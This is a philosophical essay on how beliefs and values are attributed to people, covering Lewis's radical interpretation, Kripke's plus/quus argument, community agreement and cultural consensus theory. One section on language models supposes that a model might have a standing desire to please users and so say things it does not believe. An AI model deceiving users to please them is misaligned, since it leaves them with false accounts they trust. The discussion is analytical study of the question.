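The *Principle of Charity* excludes the rival reading. In its crude form, we ascribe our own beliefs and desires to Karl as far as the other constraints allow. Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences between Karl's life and ours. The same method of learning must lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. The same basic values must also lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly the desires we ascribe to him. If Karl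 has often seen lions kill people on the ground and never in trees, a method of learning like ours would not make him think trees more dangerous, and values like ours would not make him want to be eaten. But if everyone he trusted had told him that lions hunt in treetops, we could ascribe that belief to him. Because the match need only be rough, we can also allow for tastes he may have learned from his upbringing, such as a liking for raw eel.

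The remaining four principles concern language:

- *Truthfulness* links what "Ionlay!" means to Karl's attitudes towards saying it. If it means that a lion is present, he should want to avoid shouting it when there is no lion, and should expect the same of the people he talks to. This excludes a reading on which the word means that the coast is clear.
- *Generativity* requires rules of meaning that someone could state in full, and preferably simple ones. It counts against a dictionary in which the word means "lion" on weekdays and "rabbit" at weekends.
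- *Manifestation* requires Karl's beliefs to show, normally, in what he is disposed to say. It excludes a Karl who believes that trees are deadly, has no reason to hide this and would never say so.
- The *Triangle Principle* requires his beliefs and desires to come out the same in his language and in ours.

Lewis thought that desires should have their own manifestation principle, but did not see how to state it. He favoured a method in which the interpreter uses Charity and Rationalization to determine what Karl wants before considering what his words mean.

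These two principles can conflict over the man with the watch. Rationalization favours the reading on which he valued the watch more than the savings, because it makes the purchase sensible. Charity may favour the impulse reading, if we think someone in his position ought to prefer the savings. Lewis expected such conflicts, and gives "the confused desires of a compulsive thief" as a possible case in which no reading fits every constraint and different compromises give different answers.

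### The best interpretation as the standard

*Interpretivism* is the view that to have a belief or desire is to be aptly interpretable as having it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, calls the scheme of interpretation that best satisfies the constraints "ipso facto correct". By then he had decided that the scheme should cover everyone of Karl's kind. He compares Karl to a Texas Instruments 58C calculator. If a hardware state stores a number in register 17 in normal machines, a defective machine in that state also has the number in register 17, even if the state works differently there. Similarly, Karl might desire fame even though the best interpretation of him alone would not include that desire, because he is in the state that works as a desire for fame in most people.

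The way other people's minds work therefore helps to determine what Karl wants, but their opinions of him do not. Everyone who knows Karl could agree that he doesn't care about fame and still be wrong. The same is true of the five friends of the man with the watch. Even if they knew every physical fact about him, their agreement would not make their reading correct. A reading is correct because it satisfies the constraints better than any other, and all five might have weighed the constraints badly.

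Interpretivists disagree about what makes an interpretation the best one. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, compares their answers using a parable about a Catholic parishioner. She attends mass every Sunday and professes the creed, but tells her bible study group that she is unsure about Easter. The priest thinks she believes in the resurrection and the deacon thinks she does not, although they agree about everything she does and about what she thinks and feels from moment to moment.

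As Curry presents him, Donald Davidson thought the correct interpretation of her is the one that makes her most intelligible as a rational agent. Davidson held that people who interpret each other while talking about a shared world have to recognise one public truth, including about what each of them believes. On this view, either the priest or the deacon must lack evidence or be reasoning badly.

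Daniel Dennett regards beliefs and desires as real patterns in behaviour, and holds that the best interpretation is the one that predicts the most behaviour most usefully. If the priest predicted his parishioners better than the deacon did over their careers, Dennett would prefer the priest's reading. He allows that two interpretations could predict equally well and still disagree, and holds that no deeper fact would then decide between them, but he considers such ties negligible in practice. This seems optimistic for values, because a friend who blames the man's purchases on temptation and one who attributes them to taste can predict them equally well.

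The philosopher J. R. G. Williams argues in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021) that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational, where being rational includes responding to good reasons as well as being consistent. Williams first uses biological function to settle what perceptions and intentions represent, then looks for the most rational assignment of beliefs and desires to the inner states between them. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, tests this on Sally, who dodges a rock. On a perverse reading, she wants the rock to hit her, believes it is flying away and believes that stepping aside will magically turn it round. This reading is consistent and explains her movement, but Williams can reject it because Sally has reason to avoid pain and to believe what she sees.

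But as Pautz points out, Williams says much less about reasons for desires than about reasons for beliefs. Pautz suggests that feelings could supply the missing reasons, since pain might give anyone who feels it a reason to want it to stop. That would help with Sally but not much with the watch, because neither friend interprets the man as wanting pain.

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that morality constrains interpretation at all. People can easily imagine agents with no morals, and can interpret the ones they meet, because such agents may still have orderly beliefs and desires. Someone who fails to make even simple deductions is much harder to imagine. If Chalmers is right, an interpreter who charitably supposed that a ruthless colleague had a conscience would be mistaken, and a theory of correct interpretation should not count that attribution as correct.

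### Who fixes the constraints

Lewis took his constraints from common sense. Everyone has the concepts of belief and desire, so he thought the theory defining them must consist of platitudes everyone shares, perhaps in an unfamiliar arrangement. He excluded specialised scientific findings "on pain of changing the subject". He also anticipated the complaint that charity measures Karl only against our own opinion of what people ought to want, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

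This makes agreement a standard again, but only for the constraints. On Lewis's account, a community can be wrong about Karl but not very wrong about what it is to want something. Similarly, chess players who all misjudge who is winning a game cannot all be wrong about how bishops move.

It is harder to say whether the constraints are more than habits of interpretation. An interpreter who followed crude charity would come very close to the bias that Ginosar Yaari and colleagues found, in which people's own values influence how they describe their friends. Lewis's improved version is more careful, because the interpreter considers Karl's evidence first and allows for differences in his basic values. But the interpreter still uses our basic values as the starting point for working out Karl's, so if everyone in a community misunderstood their own basic values, they would misunderstand his in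 the same way.

The imagined community takes a hungry man's eating as a sign that he hates food. This reading violates Rationalization, so Lewis could say that the community's members lack the concept of desire and are talking about something else. Yet they use their readings to decide how to help people, much as we use ours. If a concept counts as the concept of desire because it is used this way, then they have the concept and are wrong about the hungry man. If it must instead fit the platitudes about desire, they are not wrong about desire, and we need a further reason to feed him.

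Another objection, from *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, is that anything Karl does trivially confirms Charity and Rationalization, on one understanding of them. The lion example supports this for Rationalization applied to a single action, since a strange enough belief can justify almost any desire. Charity is harder to satisfy over a lifetime, because it limits the beliefs an interpreter may ascribe. Lewis also treats it as an empirical claim that some set of beliefs and desires fits nearly every human being, and presumably none would fit a body that twitched at random.

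Still, new facts about Karl can count against a particular reading of him but not against the constraints that define a correct reading. Williams leaves more room for error, because he treats facts about what is justified as a basic part of the world. A whole community could then be wrong about what is reasonable to want, as well as about Karl. But if people can discover these facts only through their own judgements of what is reasonable, a mistake they all shared would be very hard to detect.

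### When two interpretations tie

In 1974 Lewis accepted that two imperfect readings of someone's beliefs and desires could fit the constraints equally well, but not that two different readings could both fit them all perfectly. He called this a credo. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. He could have responded to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in the same way. But the credo gives no reason to expect that the missing constraint exists, and no proof that two readings fit the known constraints perfectly could refute it.

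In the 1983 postscripts, Lewis considers what follows if several schemes tie for best. Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the schemes conflict. One can then credit him only with what all the best schemes assign, or, "more daringly", with everything that any of them assigns. Suppose two readings of the man with the watch tie. Both give some value to the watch and the money but rank them in opposite orders. On the cautious option, he values both but there is no fact about which he values more, while on the daring option, he values each more than the other. An assistant could not use either option to decide whether to hold the payment.

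The cautious option also relies on agreement, but between interpretations that satisfy the constraints equally well, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Even if the friends all favoured one of these interpretations, that would not make it satisfy the constraints better than the others.

### Community norms and individual models

The philosopher Bruno Mölder wants a standard that ordinary people can meet. As Curry explains, Mölder thinks that the parishioner believes whatever a normal interpreter in the community would take her to believe, given all the accessible evidence about her. This comes close to making agreement the standard. The community can be wrong while it lacks some of that evidence, but once it has all of it, its ordinary way of reading people determines what she believes. But Mölder does not say which community counts, and the congregation might side with the priest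 while the diocese sides with the deacon.

Curry rejects the community standard for one relative to each interpreter. Every interpreter has a model of what someone with a given belief is like, and an attribution is correct if the target's dispositions fit that interpreter's model well enough. The priest's model emphasises taking part in the life of the church, and the deacon's emphasises accepting its teaching. The parishioner fits the priest's model but not the deacon's, so both men are right. Curry compares them to a person and a bear who see a raspberry as different shades of red, with neither misperceiving it. A community's model is only an abstraction from its members' models, and a member with an unusual model is no less correct. The parishioner's own word does not settle the question either, because she too applies her own model.

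Curry (2021) argues in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* that interpreters can still be mistaken on this view. In his example, George pretends to be a vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia, and she concludes that he thinks eating meat is wrong. Her model of that belief includes avoiding meat in private and sincerely condemning factory farming. George does neither, so Nadia is wrong by her own model. If he had fooled the whole office, everyone there would be wrong too.

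Curry's argument mainly concerns belief, but he applies the view to most attitudes, and it extends naturally to values. Suppose two groups of fully informed friends interpret the man with the watch in opposite ways. Mölder would treat the conflict as a reason to revise one of the readings. Curry could accept both, if each group's reading fitted its own model of what it is to value something. He therefore accepts part of the agreement view, since people who share a model cannot be wrong, by their own standard, about what counts as valuing a watch. But he denies that their agreement settles which reading is correct, because a lone dissenter with a different model can also be right.

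The drawback is that people can no longer decide what to do by asking which attribution is correct. The priest wants to strengthen a faith he thinks the parishioner has, and the deacon wants to instil one he thinks she lacks. Curry treats the choice between their models as a practical question of which better serves their purposes.

Curry also thinks that beliefs can depend on interpreters and still be real. In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, he compares them to poisons, which share no chemical property but all harm living things. One of his examples is Alicja, who bets on how her friends Jan and Lena will bet. If she wrongly believes that they expect Poland to qualify for the World Cup, she will probably lose money. Her losses would independently test whether her friends fit her model, but not whether her model is better than someone else's.

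### Language models and values nobody has observed

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider it an open question whether large language models meet the interpretivist standard for beliefs and desires. A system meets this standard if its behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires explain it best. In support, the paper cites coding agents that break a task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. But it also notes that users set these agents' goals, that the agents it discusses start each session without memories, and that training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of desires.

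They think the most serious problem is instability, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They offer two replies, which interpret the same outputs differently. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. The second is that the model may have the same desire in every conversation, such as to please the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. Lewis's Manifestation Principle would normally count against the second reply, but it makes an exception for anyone with a special reason to deceive, and a strong desire to please could be such a reason.

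De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people care about many things they never get a chance to act on. Most people have never had to deal with a scorpion in their bedroom, yet de Font-Reaulx is confident that even a complete stranger, Emmanuel Macron's cousin, would not want one there tonight. The confidence comes from other values that the cousin very probably has, such as health. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could make the same inference, because people value many things as means to others. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

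V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The probabilities are the person's own. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. If she sees no value in the vaccine itself, being vaccinated is worth −10 − (−30) = 20 to her. If she believed she was already immune, being vaccinated would be worth nothing to her. An observer who recorded only that she chose the vaccine might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and would then learn nothing about her attitude to flu.

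Lewis's improved charity also derives desires from basic values and beliefs. In both cases, the derivation needs a correct starting point. If an interpreter reverses the sign of every intrinsic value, the formula reverses every derived value too. On this interpretation, Miriam values flu at +100 and being vaccinated at −20. These values fit together exactly as well as the originals. The fact that she got the vaccine counts against them, but only if we assume that she acts to get what she values, which is Lewis's Rationalization Principle.

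De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is almost harmless. If the person's evidence makes the mistake understandable, Lewis's principles imply that the person does want to smoke, even if every interpreter agrees that someone better informed would not want to. This attribution does not settle whether the AI should give the person cigarettes.

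## Kripke's plus and quus, and agreement with a community

Lewis assumed that the physical facts about Karl settle what he wants and what his words mean, apart from occasional ties. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that no fact about a person settles even what they mean by a plus sign. He drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, along with a reply to it that depends on other people's agreement.

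### 68 + 57

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. Until now, the sceptic suggests, she has used "plus" for a different function, *quaddition* or "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic suggests that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. Kripke calls this suggestion "absolutely wild". But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic asks her to name that fact.

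As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her behaviour and her mind. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, concludes that the argument is therefore not about the limits of her knowledge. If she cannot find a fact that settles what she meant, even with everything in view, there is no such fact. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows a person's whole policy but nothing about what goes on inside them. Kripke's sceptic allows more evidence than that and still argues that none of it settles what she meant.

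Her past sums do not show which function she meant, because addition and quaddition give the same answer to all of them. She might say that she learned a general method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count", since she may have meant a procedure that matches counting until one of the heaps reaches 57. When she introspects, she may find that adding has a distinctive feel, or she may picture a column of figures, but neither determines what she should write under 68 and 57.

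Her dispositions look more promising, since she was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, but Kripke raises three objections. First, dispositions are finite, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to live to add. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions fixed meaning, someone who always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28 would be giving the right answer to a different sum. Third, what she means bears on what she *should* say, while a disposition concerns only what she will say.

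Boghossian finds the point about finite dispositions unconvincing. Physicists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything else that would be true if such gases existed, so we might likewise accept claims about what she would say with unlimited time. The point about mistakes is harder to answer, and it closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A person who answers 28 might mean addition and have made a mistake, or might mean something else and have answered correctly.

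She could also insist that meaning addition by "plus" is a fact of its own kind, one that can't be reduced to behaviour, feelings or dispositions. Kripke calls this "desperate" because it leaves the fact mysterious. Boghossian answers that Kripke never shows why such a fact could not exist, and he adopts the view himself. Anyone who takes the same view of values does not need a community to make attributions correct, but must still explain how interpreters find out what someone values.

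### What agreement entitles people to say

Kripke regards the conclusion that nobody means anything as "insane and intolerable". In his *sceptical solution*, he concedes that no fact of the kind the sceptic asked for exists, but holds that people may still say someone means addition when her answers agree with the community's often enough, especially on simple sums, and her wrong answers look like slips. An answer of 5 to 68 + 57 does not look like a slip. The practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way other people do.

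Kripke thinks that if we consider a person entirely alone, nothing could count as that person getting a sum wrong. Comparing the person with other people makes error possible.

Kripke offers this as a condition for *asserting* that she means addition, and denies that it is a condition for the assertion to be *true*. A truth condition would be the fact the sceptic asked for, and Kripke has already agreed that there isn't one. The community's agreement therefore entitles people to say that she means addition, and they can withdraw the claim if she starts answering 5. Of the three claims about agreement, this is closest to the claim that agreement is a workable substitute when no fact is available.

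Boghossian argues that the position undermines itself. To say that talk of meaning does not state facts, Kripke needs a notion of truth on which some meaningful sentences state facts and others do not. But whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means. If there are no facts about meaning, there are none about truth either, and Kripke cannot draw the contrast he needs. A similar view confined to values would escape this objection. Someone could deny that there is any fact about whether the man with the watch valued it more than his savings, while accepting that sentences have meanings. But they would need a reason other than Kripke's argument, which cannot be confined to values.

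### A marriage and a salary

Kripke's argument applies to desires as well as words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to smoke a particular brand of cigar. The sceptic can ask what fact about the smoker makes one cigar satisfy the desire and not another. McGinn, in *Morality and the Skeptical Paradox*, extends the argument to promises and virtues, and says that a virtuous person's behaviour, experiences and dispositions do not constitute the virtue.

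Quus has a close parallel in values. In ten years of marriage, Ruth has put her marriage first whenever it conflicted with her work. No job she was offered ever paid more than £90,000. Now a firm abroad offers her £250,000 for a post that would keep her away most of the year. Her friends say that she values her marriage above her work, so by her own values she should refuse. A sceptic says that she has always valued putting the marriage first *unless* a job pays more than £200,000, so by her own values she should accept.

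All her past choices fit both accounts. She remembers telling herself that her marriage came before any job, but perhaps "any job" meant only the sort of job she had come across. Her tenderness towards her husband is also compatible with either value. Suppose she is disposed to take the post. If her dispositions fix her values, then she never valued her marriage above a job that paid this much, and it makes no sense to say that the money tempted her away from what she cared about.

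On Kripke's solution, people are entitled to say that Ruth puts her marriage first if she mostly makes the choices they expect from someone with that value, and if her departures from it look like lapses, perhaps followed by regret or an apology. They need not put their own marriages first, because they compare her conduct with a shared idea of how a person with that value behaves. This differs from addition, where they compare her answers with their own.

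A community's agreement supports claims about a person's values less well than claims about which arithmetic rule she follows. Nobody adds the way the quus hypothesis predicts, but some people would give up a value for a large enough offer. Ruth's friends might agree about her only because none of them has ever had to consider such an offer.

Ruth takes the post, and her husband, friends and colleagues all conclude that she values her work more than her marriage. She disagrees, and says she went because money worries were wrecking the marriage. If their agreement is the standard of correctness, she is wrong, whatever her reasons were.

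### Room for everyone to be wrong

Wittgenstein insisted that if whatever seems right to a person is right, it makes no sense to speak of "right" at all. Comparing people with their community restores the difference between seeming right and being right for each of them, but not for the community, whose shared judgement can't be checked against anything further. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, holds that no philosopher can seriously deny that words can be used correctly or incorrectly, because this is what makes an utterance a judgement and not just noise. Defenders of the community view have to explain why this distinction does not apply to judgements that everyone shares.

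Crispin Wright accepted the consequence in a 1980 book on Wittgenstein, writing that for the community "there is no authority, so no standard to meet". McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, calls this a kind of idealism because it would make how things are depend on what people agree to say about them. He still thinks meaning requires a shared practice. Boghossian asks what could support this requirement once McDowell has rejected the idea that correctness consists in agreement, and finds no answer in McDowell's paper.

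Boghossian's own objection is that a whole community can be disposed to make the same mistake. If one person calls a horse-like cow a "horse" on a dark night, 17,000 others would too, because the mistake comes from bad light and ordinary eyesight. If correct use is whatever the community is disposed to do, then nobody has made a mistake, and "horse" means "horse or cow". On that view, every common illusion would change the meaning of some word in the same way.

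Attributions of values are at least as vulnerable. If everyone in a town takes a shy person's silence for indifference to others, then on the community view they are right, and "indifferent" in that town means "indifferent or shy". A defender could reply that only judgements made in good conditions count, such as seeing the cow in daylight or knowing the shy person for a long time. But then the conditions separate good judgements from bad ones, and Boghossian sees no remaining reason to prefer the community's good judgements to an individual's.

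Kripke's version avoids this problem because it sets no truth conditions. Boghossian, following Warren Goldfarb and McGinn, doubts that even its conditions for assertion need to mention the community. People could say that Jones means addition if he has given the sum in most cases so far, a condition that mentions only Jones. And someone who knew that drink or old age had made them unreliable at arithmetic would not require Jones to agree with them. Agreement with another person matters only when that person has been getting the sums right, and only because it shows that Jones is getting them right too.

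Much of this applies to Ruth. A colleague who knew that he envied her success would be foolish to judge what she values by his own expectations. But mathematics determines the answer to 68 + 57, whereas whether putting a marriage first permits a year abroad may depend entirely on what people think a marriage requires. The community may therefore have a larger role in fixing what a value requires than in fixing what an arithmetical rule requires. This does not show that the community settles whether Ruth has the value.

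### Whether the interpreters agree

Someone has to interpret Ruth's friends to find out whether they agree about her. Two of them say, "She puts her work first." One may mean that she would always choose work over her husband, and the other only that she would do so for a very large salary. Questions about imaginary job offers could reveal this difference, but the friends can answer only so many questions, and they might still differ on one that nobody asked. The sceptic can also reinterpret "agree" in the same way as "plus", so that two people count as agreeing if they have given the same verdicts so far.

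Kripke anticipated this objection. He replied that any description of a practice has to use somebody's language, and that people who continue rules differently might understand the word "agreement" differently. He thought this would count against the description only if describing the practice required doing without language altogether. The reply is reasonable for someone who, like Kripke, is only describing the conditions under which people make assertions.

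It gives much less support to the claim that agreement is the standard of correctness. If Ruth's friends are right about her because they agree, we can ask what makes it correct that they agree. If the answer is that observers of the friends agree that they do, the same question arises about the observers, and so on without end. If the friends simply do agree, then at least some facts about people's minds do not depend on a shared reading, and a defender has to say why Ruth's values are not among them. The defender could define agreement by physical facts, such as producing the same words or ticking the same boxes, but people can tick the same box and mean different things by it. Boghossian doubts whether anyone can spell out the right sort of agreement without mentioning what people think or intend.

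The problem is milder for anyone who treats agreement as evidence. They can accept that there are facts about what the friends think and that ticked boxes are an imperfect guide to those facts. Their measure of agreement then has some error, like any other measure.

### Judgements that settle what they are about

Wright later gave up the community view and proposed a way of telling when judgements settle a matter and when they only report it. Suppose that, in suitable conditions, the following is true:

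Ruth puts her marriage first ⇔ competent judges think that she does

It could be true because the judges are good at detecting what she values, or because their judgments determine what she values. Wright's *order-of-determination test* distinguishes these two explanations. Being red, for example, might consist in looking red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, but being square does not consist in looking square, because measuring a shape with a ruler can show that everyone misjudged it.

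Under this test, judgements determine the facts only if reflection alone shows that the judges will be right in the stated conditions. If people know this only from the judges' record of success, the judges are tracking the facts rather than determining them. The conditions must also be more specific than "whatever it takes to be right", and they must not presuppose the facts that the judgements are supposed to determine.

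Shared readings of someone's long-standing values seem bound to fail as a test of what those values are. Even if we required Ruth's judges to have known her for years, to bear no grudges and to have read her diaries, a false assumption could still mislead them. Boghossian makes a related point against theories that define meaning by what people would say in ideal conditions. Someone with a perfect view of a currawong, an Australian bird, may judge it to be a magpie because he believes that magpies look like that, or because the Pope told him so and he trusts the Pope on everything. Countless other beliefs could lead him to the same mistake. To rule out every assumption that could mislead Ruth's judges, we would already need to know a great deal about what people like her value.

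Wright's proposal works better for intentions, when the person judges their own. If Ruth thinks it over and concludes that she intends to be home for Christmas, her conclusion seems to make it true. The same could hold for a value that consists largely in a commitment, such as a resolution to put the marriage first from now on. The proposal is much less plausible for how much she has cared about her husband over ten years, because she could sincerely misjudge that.

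On this account, Ruth's word about her resolution outweighs everyone else's unless she is deceiving herself. Her friends may say their unanimity shows that she is. If unanimity were enough to overrule her, the community would again be the standard. If they need further evidence, such as her signature on a ten-year lease for a one-person flat, that evidence counts against her whether or not they all agree.

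### Matching a profile that people recognise

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, gives the community a smaller role. On his account, having an attitude is mainly having dispositions that match a *stereotype*, the cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic of someone with that attitude. In one of his examples, someone who values their marriage willingly spends time working through tensions, doesn't seriously consider an affair, will compromise on a career and feels alarm when their spouse seems to cool toward them. These dispositions include private feelings as well as conduct.

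By default, "people" here means well-educated English speakers, or a narrower group where a term is new or local. Their shared understanding determines the profile but not who fits it, so they could all agree about Ruth and still be wrong, for instance because nobody knows that she lies awake worrying about the marriage. Curry's interpreters can be wrong in a similar way, but each has their own model, whereas Schwitzgebel's stereotypes are usually shared.

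Schwitzgebel thinks nothing deeper than the profile matters. He imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleasure when they do, and praise one another for it. He thinks they value molybdenum over gold, even if they have only balsa wood inside them. He defends this partly as a choice about which patterns deserve important words such as "value", and says that "There's a politics" in that choice.

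The account suits broad values that have a familiar pattern of behavior, thought and feeling, such as loving baseball or valuing a marriage. It also allows for people who fit a profile only in part. Schwitzgebel says such a person "kind of" has the attitude and then describes the pattern, which may be the right thing to say about the man with the watch. But people show a disposition only when all else is equal, and a foul mood can excuse a failure to show it. Whether tiredness excuses the man's purchase still depends on a normative assumption, which is now part of the profile.

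*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) disputes the account as a theory of belief. One worry about applying it to values is that it explains little. If valuing her marriage just is a pattern in what Ruth does and feels, then saying that she refused earlier jobs *because* she valued her marriage only places the refusals within that pattern.

Ruth's denial carries little weight on this account, because Schwitzgebel says that what people would say about themselves is a minor part of many of the most morally significant attitudes, including how much someone values a marriage. The others' verdict has no weight of its own. If she rings her husband every night, flies home whenever he is low and would resign if he asked her to, she fits most of the profile and the others have misread her. Her position is weaker if she rejects the profile itself and says that valuing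 a marriage has nothing to do with compromising on a career. By Schwitzgebel's default, she is then mistaken about what the attitude is, unless she belongs to a group that defines it differently.

### Growing into a reading

Shared readings might also be right because people change to fit them. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares everyday psychology to chess. People who learn chess train themselves to follow its rules and strategies, and can then understand what other players are doing. If an opponent makes a baffling move, they assume that one of them has made a mistake and try to work out which, rather than look for another set of rules that would explain the move. McGeer thinks that people similarly learn to believe, want and act in ways their community can understand, and that they correct one another when someone fails to.

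McGeer describes values as desires that we think we ought to have and try to regulate ourselves by. A child whose parents keep telling her that she is generous may start to check herself when she is about to be mean, and "she values generosity" can become true partly because people said it. Armstrong's inherited modules could all be wrong together, but on McGeer's explanation a person's own efforts bring her closer to how others interpret her.

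Tadeusz Zawidzki, who holds a similar view, calls the process *mindshaping*. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* describes it as making the members of a group more alike, and so easier to read, when their minds could otherwise differ in countless ways. Mindshaping has to change minds, not only behaviour, and it must not depend on reading minds. McGeer and Zawidzki put shaping first, whereas Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, treats the two abilities as complementary. A parent who corrects a child's motives, for example, needs some idea of what they are.

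McGeer supports the view with cases where understanding fails in both directions. Autistic people often have trouble understanding non-autistic people, who have just as much trouble understanding them. If reading minds were simply a skill that autistic people lacked, non-autistic people should do better. We would expect trouble in both directions if people best understand those who regulate themselves by the same norms. This also limits how far anyone should trust interpreters' agreement about a person from another culture.

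If McGeer and Zawidzki are right, agreement is evidence of what someone values, at least where the interpreters and the target grew up with the same norms. The evidence is strongest for values that people openly teach and hold one another to, such as fairness or loyalty. It is weaker where pressure can make people act as if they held a value when they don't. McGeer grants that some of these norms are unjust, including norms about gender. Suppose everyone expects married women to want to stay at home, and punishes those who don't. Most will stay at home, so predictions based on this shared reading will come true whether or not the women want to be there. Successful prediction is then not an independent check on the reading, because the interpreters' pressure helped to bring about the behaviour.

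The account does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask which norm people are training themselves to follow. But it treats Ruth's refusal to accept everyone's reading as a normal part of the practice. The others ask her to explain herself, and she can give reasons, apologise, or protest that nobody would draw the same conclusion about a husband who worked abroad. On McGeer's account, her authority about her own mind depends on her readiness to make her words and conduct match. If she turns down an extension of the contract and comes home, she helps make what she said about herself true. She might instead grow tired of arguing, accept that she is someone who puts work first, and begin to live that way. Everyone's reading would then be correct, though it might have been wrong on the day she left.

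## Cultural consensus theory: working out the right answers from agreement alone

The people around Ruth share some understanding of what putting a marriage first involves. A visitor who wanted to learn it would have to ask them, without knowing in advance which answers were right or whom to trust. Anthropologists are often in this position. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) gave them a statistical method called cultural consensus theory. An anthropologist asks several people the same questions, and the method estimates both the right answers and how much each person knows from their answers alone.

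The method assumes that people who know a subject agree about it. Tennis players' answers to questions about tennis will resemble each other more than non-players' answers will, because the players have all learned the same game. Romney and colleagues were encouraged by the work of the anthropologist Boster, who had walked Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. Boster took this as a sign of knowledge, although a person with a fixed misconception would repeat it just as consistently.

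### From matches to competence

Each informant i has a *competence* D_i, the probability of knowing the answer to any given question. An informant who does not know picks one of the L options at random. The chance of a right answer is therefore D_i + (1 − D_i)/L.

Two informants i and j give the same answer if both know it, which has probability D_i D_j. They also match if one knows and the other guesses right, with probability D_i(1 − D_j)/L + D_j(1 − D_i)/L, or if neither knows and both guess the same option, with probability (1 − D_i)(1 − D_j)/L. The terms divided by L add up to the chance that at least one of them doesn't know, which is 1 − D_i D_j. The total probability of a match is then

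m_ij = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L

Anyone can count how often two informants match, so it helps to turn the formula round:

D_i D_j = (L·m_ij − 1)/(L − 1)

A single pair of informants gives one equation with two unknowns, their competences. Three informants form three pairs, which is enough to work out all three competences. With more informants there are more equations than unknowns, so the method finds the competences that best fit the equations.

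Suppose three interpreters answer yes-or-no questions about what various people value, and each pair matches on 82% of the questions. With L = 2, the product of any two competences is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, so each interpreter has a competence of 0.8. Each knows the answer to 80% of the questions and guesses right on half of the rest, so each is right on 90%. As a check, any two interpreters are both right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%.

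The interpreters need not be equally competent. If the first and second agree 86% of the time, the first and third 72.5%, and the second and third 70%, the products of their competences are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of the first interpreter's competence. The three competences are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

The method then uses the competences to weight the answers. On a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, a "yes" from someone with competence D multiplies the odds of "yes" by (1 + D)/(1 − D). That factor is 9 for a competence of 0.8 and 1.5 for a competence of 0.2. If two such people disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that the more competent one is right.

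### What the culture holds

The derivation needs three assumptions. One answer key applies to all the informants, their errors are independent once the key is fixed, and each informant has the same competence on every question. If these hold, differences in competence should explain nearly all of the pattern in the matches. Romney and colleagues test this with factor analysis, which finds the few underlying quantities that best account for a table of correlations. The first factor should be several times as large as the second, and every informant should score positively on it.

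They first tried the method on questions whose answers they knew. Forty-one students at the University of California, Irvine, answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences calculated from matches alone correlated at .93 with those calculated from the real answer key, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 right answers. With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, it still recovered 37. The one wrong answer from the full group was that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus, which most of the students believed. The estimated probabilities were all so close to 0 or 1 that they gave no sign this answer was doubtful.

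They then applied the method to data Weller had collected in a Guatemalan town, where 24 people had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and the average competence was .82. The method classified every disease with a confidence above .9999. Polio is contagious, but 17 of the 24 people said it was not. If all 24 had the average competence, the method would give odds of about 11 billion to one in favour of "not contagious".

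This is not a failure by the method's own standard, because "correct" here means an accurate report of what the culture holds. Romney and colleagues write of the "correct cultural response", and a later guide, *Cultural consensus theory*, refers to "culturally appropriate or correct" answers. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, defines competence by how closely someone's answers align with the group's consensus. The answer key is judged against what the town believes about polio. Agreement is evidence of that belief, but not of how polio spreads.

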